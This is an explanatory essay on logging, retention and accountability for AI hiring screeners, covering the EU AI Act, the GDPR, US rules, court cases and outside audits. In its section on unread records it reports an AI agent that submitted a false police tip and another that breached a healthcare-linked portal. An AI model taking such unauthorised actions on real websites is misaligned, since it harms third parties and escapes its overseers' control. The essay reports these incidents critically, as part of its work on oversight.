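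The delay also widens a gap in the law's coverage. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier that releases a screener in November 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems could stay outside the law permanently.

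That seems less likely for screeners built on language models, because suppliers keep replacing the underlying models. Still, providers and regulators may disagree about which changes are significant. Replacing the model would probably count, but a new prompt template might not, even though it could affect every applicant's score.

### What the draft logging standards would add

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has listed in the Official Journal for this purpose, can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. Two draft standards deal with logging. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence*, describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the logged information. The European draft, CEN's prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, builds on it and ties logging to the AI Act.

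*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described the international and European standards in June. At that time, the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one was at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment. Both were still in development in October.

The European draft defines an event as a change in a state or a set of circumstances. This includes an expected change that does not happen, so a missing reply from the mail server would count. The draft has separate requirements for several kinds of event, illustrated here with invented examples from the résumé screener:

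- **Hazardous situations:** the extracted text covers fewer pages than the file.
- **Possible substantial modifications:** the employer switches to another underlying model.
- **Monitoring after release:** the model's agreement with recruiters falls from 83% to 70%.
- **Monitoring by the deployer:** recruiters in one office suddenly overrule far more scores.

It also has extra rules for remote biometric identification.

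Like the Act, the draft is mainly about the system as a whole. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An employer might be able to show this with version numbers, settings and times, without keeping any résumé text. That would suit a privacy officer, but those records would not explain to the software engineer why the model found no evidence of testing.

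The draft could still require providers to keep some logs for much longer than six months. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. A job rejection might count as irreversible, since it is hard to undo once someone else has the job. The retention period would then depend on how long applicants take to discover a problem, which could be years for a biased model.

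The international draft covers failures in more detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German technology association's summary of an earlier version of the draft, lists error messages, failed operations, retries and referrals to a person among the things to log. Including retries is welcome because Nian and colleagues found that existing tools often omit them. Under the draft, organisations would record user identities only where privacy permits, and would decide who may read, write or delete logs.

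### Limits under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. Under the GDPR, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a specified purpose, and may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so an employer has to justify the period it chooses, and it would be a poor justification to say that old prompts might be useful one day.

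Applicants can also ask the employer to erase their data. The employer may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. The AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months starts in December 2027, and should then be a valid reason to refuse. Until then, the employer would need another reason to keep the logs, such as a possible discrimination complaint, which becomes a weaker reason as the time limits for complaints pass.

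Erasure can also harm the person who asks for it. If the software engineer had the employer delete everything in April, no evidence of the missing page would remain in September. Under the GDPR, the applicant can instead request a copy of the data, or ask the employer to hold data that it no longer needs but that the applicant needs for a legal claim. In the second case, the employer must keep the data but may do little else with them. Few applicants are likely to know about this option, so an employer could mention it in its reply to an erasure request.

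### Sensitive data for bias tests

To compare selection rates, an employer needs to know which groups its applicants belong to. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

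The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation added Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Article 4a already applies, unlike the logging duties, but it does not require an employer that only deploys a screener to test for bias.

The data must be strictly necessary for the test, and the employer must meet all of these conditions:

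- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them, for example with pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the employer documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
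- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Under the first condition, an employer could be asked why paired tests, which need no sensitive data, are not enough. The employer could reply that these tests can miss a rule that harms one group more than another, such as a deduction for foreign degrees.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop an employer from giving applicants' ethnic data to an outside auditor, although New York City's law requires an independent audit. The employer could calculate the totals itself and give the auditor only those, but the auditor would then have to trust the employer's calculation.

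Deletion creates a similar problem later, because once the employer has erased the record of each applicant's group, nobody can repeat the audit with a different method. The employer can reduce this loss by first saving the number of applicants and selections in each group, for each position and each stage of the pipeline. Very small counts may still identify someone, so the employer would have to combine or suppress them.

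### When a lawsuit overrides a deletion schedule

A court can stop an organisation from deleting logs that it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence.

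OpenAI normally removed a deleted conversation within 30 days, but the order required it to keep conversations that users had deleted, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit. The order covered consumer accounts and much of the traffic from businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose agreements said that OpenAI would retain nothing. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

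OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and the court formally lifted it in October. The company still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

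A supplier may hold a second copy of an employer's data. If the résumé pipeline had sent its prompts to OpenAI under a standard business agreement in the summer of 2025, the employer could have deleted an applicant's résumé while the same text stayed on OpenAI's servers. If the agreement bars the supplier from storing anything, this problem doesn't arise, but the employer's own log may then be the only record of what the model received.

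The publishers' argument also has some merit, because a company that is allowed to delete its logs during a lawsuit can destroy evidence against itself. An employer accused of discrimination would be tempted to do the same. Preserving a sample from the start might have served the publishers nearly as well and protected users' privacy much better, though neither side could be sure in advance that a sample would contain the relevant conversations.

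### Record-keeping rules in the United States

US federal employment rules require most private employers to keep job applications and related records for one year. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case is over.

California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep records for four years, twice the previous period, and explicitly include data from automated decision systems. This covers data about applicants, the results, and any data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. If the example employer used its screener in California, the requirement might also cover the 40,000 Dublin résumés it used to adapt the model.

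Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required deployers to keep impact assessments for at least three years. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments but still requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years.

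Illinois requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to delete an applicant's video within 30 days of the applicant's request. New York City's audit law requires employers to disclose their retention policy but does not set a retention period.

| Rule | Records | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring | Automatic logs | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring | Provider's technical documentation | Ten years after release |
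| GDPR | All personal data | No longer than the purpose requires |
| US federal rules | Job applications and related records | One year |
| California | Applications and automated-decision data | Four years |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Compliance records | At least three years |

An employer that hires in both Dublin and San Francisco will struggle to set one retention period for both offices. Deleting everything after a year would break California's rule, while keeping every Irish applicant's prompt for four years would be hard to justify under the GDPR. The simplest solution is to label each trace with the job's location and apply the local period.

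### Ways of keeping less

The parts of a trace differ greatly in how sensitive they are and how long they stay useful. Much of the conflict comes from assuming that an employer must keep or delete the whole trace.

| Method | What the employer does | Evidence it may lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate periods | Deletes résumé text, prompts and outputs early; keeps versions, times, scores and decisions longer | What the model read and wrote |
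| Pseudonyms | Replaces names with codes and stores the key elsewhere | The link to a particular applicant, if it deletes the key |
| Redaction | Removes names, addresses and similar details from stored text | The effect of those details, and an exact replay |
| Fingerprints and a restricted store | Puts fingerprints in the main log and the text in a protected store | The text itself, after deletion from the store |
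| Logged access | Records who reads which trace and why | None from the pipeline |

It is probably best to keep application content and technical records for different periods. Suppose the employer deletes the content of each Irish application after 18 months but keeps a short technical record for three years. In the third year, an investigator could still see from the recorded page counts that one applicant's résumé had two pages but the extracted text covered only one, and could find every other application with the same fault. Only the applicant's own copy of the résumé would show what the missing page said, and nobody could run the original prompt again. The employer would still need to justify the longer period, because a score linked to an applicant is personal data even without the résumé.

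Pseudonyms protect against casual browsing and limit the damage from a stolen log. The GDPR still applies while the employer holds the key linking pseudonyms to names. Pseudonyms also protect résumés poorly, because a list of jobs and dates can identify someone without a name. If the employer destroys the key, it can still count outcomes across applications, but it may be unable to find the engineer's trace when the complaint arrives.

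Redaction goes further and damages the evidence more. If a surname influenced the score, nobody can tell from a stored prompt that omits it. Redacting the text also changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the fingerprint in the original log. An employer can partly solve this by keeping the full text until the complaints period ends, then redacting it. Automatic redaction will miss some identifying details, such as the name of a small village club.

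If the hash chain includes only a résumé's fingerprint, the employer can delete the text from the restricted store and the chain will still pass every test. Erasing the résumé would make its entry impossible to check if the chain included the full text. The applicant could later produce the original file, and a matching fingerprint would prove that it was the one the employer received.

However, short content is easy to guess from its fingerprint. If scores run from 0 to 100, anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, to the content before calculating the fingerprint. The employer keeps the salt in the restricted store and deletes it with the content, which makes guessing impractical.

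Logged access is the only one of these methods that keeps the pipeline's evidence intact. For each search, the log would record the reader, the time, the case number and the traces they opened, so a recruiter who looked up a neighbour's application would leave a record. This deters misuse but does not prevent it, and it does not help an applicant whose data a thief has already copied. The access log also contains data about staff and could expose an employee who was quietly checking a suspicion of discrimination, so it needs its own limits on who may read it and for how long.

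Whichever methods an employer chooses, it needs a way to suspend deletion. The program that erases old content should first check for open complaints, and staff who receive a complaint should be able to freeze the relevant traces the same day. In a possible case of bias, the relevant traces include those for the other applications for the job, because an investigator needs them to compare how applicants were treated.

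## Who is responsible when a person approved?

An employer that has kept its traces can usually name the recruiter who approved a rejection. Supporters of named approval argue that this establishes who is responsible, because an identifiable person had the power to refuse and must now explain why they did not. Critics argue that naming the recruiter often shifts blame from the people who chose the software and set the pace of work to someone with little real control.

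The supporters mainly argue that a recruiter who expects questions about a rejection has a reason to read the file first. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. An employer that names its recruiters but questions them only about their speed shouldn't expect the same benefit.

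### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) gives the best-known statement of the critics' view in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish says this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

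One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The recruiter who saw one page of a two-page résumé was in a similar position, because the wrong decision looked reasonable on the screen.

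Elish opens with a harder case, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. So an operator can be clearly at fault and still take a larger share of the blame than their control over the system justifies.

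### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) makes a related argument about law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases or make up for its inflexibility. The more recent finding that paid testers blocked only about 14% of dangerous commands is consistent with this.

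The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that when people assume oversight works, officials feel safer adopting a doubtful algorithm, and the vendors and policymakers behind it face less accountability for the harm it does. A vendor can reply that a person made the final decision. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

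Green's first claim is about evidence and has held up. The second is mainly about incentives and is much harder to test, because nobody can easily count the tools that agencies would have rejected if they had expected less from human reviewers.

Defenders of named approval can accept most of this and still argue for giving approvers real control. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that proposals for human oversight rarely state which person reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system. An organisation can specify all three. It can also require that approvers have the authority to refuse and enough time to decide, as the EU's AI Act will partly do for hiring from December 2027, and it can record whether they had both. The logs could include each recruiter's permissions, cases per hour and refusal rate, and whether refusing affected their appraisal. If nobody has refused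 a recommendation in a year, either the recommendations were excellent or approvers had no real power to refuse.

Approval records can help the approver, but an employer could also use them to make the approver's position worse. For example, it could require recruiters to tick a box marked "I have read the whole file" before continuing. The box would give them no extra time to read, and it would strengthen the case against them if something went wrong. Whether recording helps the approver therefore depends on whether the employer also records the decisions of the people who set the approver's working conditions.

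### Two hundred approvals in an hour

Suppose the employer has bought its screener from a vendor. A recruiter approves 200 of the model's recommendations in an hour without changing any. One was to reject an applicant who had stopped work for 14 months during cancer treatment. The drafted reason was "no recent continuous employment", although the job criteria do not require recent continuous employment. The applicant complains of disability discrimination, and an investigator upholds the complaint.

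The recruiter had an average of 18 seconds for each application. At the reading speed in the earlier example, reading 200 résumés of 800 words each would take more than 11 hours.

| Who | What the records could show | What they would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiter | Had authority to refuse; approved all 200; never opened this résumé | Whether the recruiter read the drafted reason, or felt free to refuse |
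| Manager | Set a target of 200 an hour; received two messages saying it left no time to read | What the manager said in person, and what pressure came from above |
| Employer | Released the screener without testing how it treats career breaks | Whether anyone senior understood the risk |
| Vendor | Wrote a prompt template that favours continuous employment; advised customers to read every rejected résumé | Whether it knew of the effect, and whether the template caused this low score |

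The timing is strong evidence against the manager, because nobody could have met the target and read the files. It does not clear the recruiter, because the drafted reason was four words long, and 18 seconds is enough to read it and notice that it cites something not among the criteria. A recruiter who was unsure could have referred the case to someone senior, if the employer allowed that.

An investigator could learn more by comparing the recruiter with others who had the same target. If nine others opened a third of the résumés and refused several recommendations a day, the recruiter seems to be at fault. If all ten approved nearly everything, and began opening résumés once the employer halved the target, the target seems to be the main problem.

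The comparison is possible only if the target is on record, with a date and the name of whoever set it, and that record may well be missing. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose has entries for approvals, waivers and attestations, and a workload target is not clearly any of these. The employer could then have 200 log entries with the recruiter's name and none with the manager's. Anyone who assigned blame from that log would unintentionally create a moral crumple zone. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe liability without accountability as "punishment without proof", and dismissing the recruiter over one log entry would come close to it.

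The vendor's advice to read every rejected résumé is also somewhat suspect. If the vendor sold the screener by promising that recruiters could clear 200 applications an hour, it knew that few customers would follow the advice. The sales material would then be as relevant to responsibility as the model card, but it is unlikely to be in any log.

Finally, the investigator should search the other 199 applications for career breaks. Most rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down, so the same mistake may have affected others who did not complain.

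### How courts have divided responsibility

Courts have so far been reluctant to let an organisation shift responsibility to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered the case of a customer misled by the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told Moffatt that it was possible to buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page of the same website, the airline did not accept applications after travel.

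Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

No employee took part in the Air Canada chat, so the case does not directly settle who is responsible when a person approves the answer. But the legal test was whether the airline took reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a company could use records of testing and approval to argue that it took such care. If an employee had carelessly approved the wrong answer, that would presumably have counted against the airline too.

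Air Canada's lack of evidence also counted against it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline denied the claims in general terms but provided no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. The tribunal assumed that the missing fare evidence would not have helped Air Canada and accepted Moffatt's figure. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but an employer that cannot produce its logs might face a similar assumption elsewhere.

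The American case *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor of hiring software can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later, so a careful human review seems unlikely.

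In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the federal district court for Northern California let Mobley's main claims go ahead. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and Judge Rita Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating a function such as hiring to a third party. Workday could therefore be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the rejection of candidates to it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the court rejected Workday's description of itself as merely providing a tool that applied the employers' criteria. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling was not a finding that the software is biased.

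Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin allowed further claims in June 2026. One alleges that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps, much like the invented case above. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

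Human approval is now central to Workday's defence. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin not to let applicants sue as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Green warned about this kind of argument, but it may still be right for some employers. A recruiter who read every file and often disagreed with the software delegated much less than one who clicked through 200 recommendations.

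Some of the other arguments are about missing records. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of them. It also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. A trace for each application, like the sample trace for the software engineer, would show whether the model scored it.

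Workday adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for Workday, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age group at both sets of employers. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

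Neither case has an individual approver as a defendant. US federal discrimination law generally holds the employer liable, not the employee who made the decision, so a recruiter faces more risk from the employer's own disciplinary process than from a court. It is also easiest to leave the quota, and whoever set it, out of that process.

### What legislators have proposed

Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer there could not answer a claim from the applicant with the cancer treatment by pointing to the screener's recommendation. As Mills describes it, the law is aimed at employers and would not determine how an employer and its vendor should share the cost.

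Australia may go further. A parliamentary committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations in its final report, delivered on 24 November 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. As Neely (2026) summarises Recommendation 22 in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, when an AI agent carries out a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. This is advice to the government and not yet law. It rules out blaming the agent but doesn't specify whether the person or the company should be accountable, which is most of the dispute about the recruiter.

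Neely concludes that organisations need a record, made before anyone complains, of who authorised an agent, what limits applied and what happened. He thinks a chat log is enough for low-stakes work such as drafting a summary, but that fuller records become necessary when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. This distinction is hard to apply in hiring, because a summary that omits half of a résumé can determine the outcome even though the agent has not spent money or made any commitment.

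### When nobody reads the record

A record can be used to hold someone responsible only after somebody reads it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

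Anthropic later established which model had sent the tip and when, so it presumably had the evidence for much of those two months. More logging would not have helped much if nobody was looking at the logs. The company has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of incident rather than detecting it sooner.

OpenAI had a similar delay. In June 2026 one of its agents breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, but the breach did not become public until September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support a mandatory reporting system for such incidents.

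An organisation can rarely read every trace, so it matters how it chooses which ones to read. A random sample can easily miss a rare problem, as with the prescriptions in Utah. A simple program that flags every form sent to an outside website would catch a case like the Philadelphia tip the same day, if the log includes tool calls and a named person has to deal with each flag by a deadline. Random samples are still worth reading because they can reveal problems nobody thought to write a rule for.

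### Who may inspect the records

An organisation's internal auditors are usually the first readers. They can often see everything, including a manager's emails about quotas, but they work for the organisation they examine and seldom publish their findings. Regulators are independent and can sometimes demand records, but they may lack the staff or the will, as New York City's enforcement of its audit law showed.

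AI developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

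In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If an assessor had discovered the Philadelphia tip in August, a two-month delay would have left the police no better informed.

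Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

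| Inspector | Access | Publication | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal auditors | Often all of the organisation's records | Rarely, and with its consent | They work for the organisation they examine |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Varies with the law | Staff, expertise and willingness to look |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Yes, with narrow redactions | Anthropic grants the access |
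| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | OpenAI has a say in what they examine |
| Outside auditors at six companies | Depends on the terms of each appointment | Depends on the same terms | The commitment is voluntary |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed. The Australian committee's earlier advice, in October, was closer to the banking model. It recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

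METR and the other embedded assessors examine companies that develop AI, and the six companies' auditors will too. They might discover that a model penalises career breaks, but they would not see the quota an employer in Dublin set for its recruiters. The employer's records will probably stay unread unless its own auditors, a regulator or a court asks for them.
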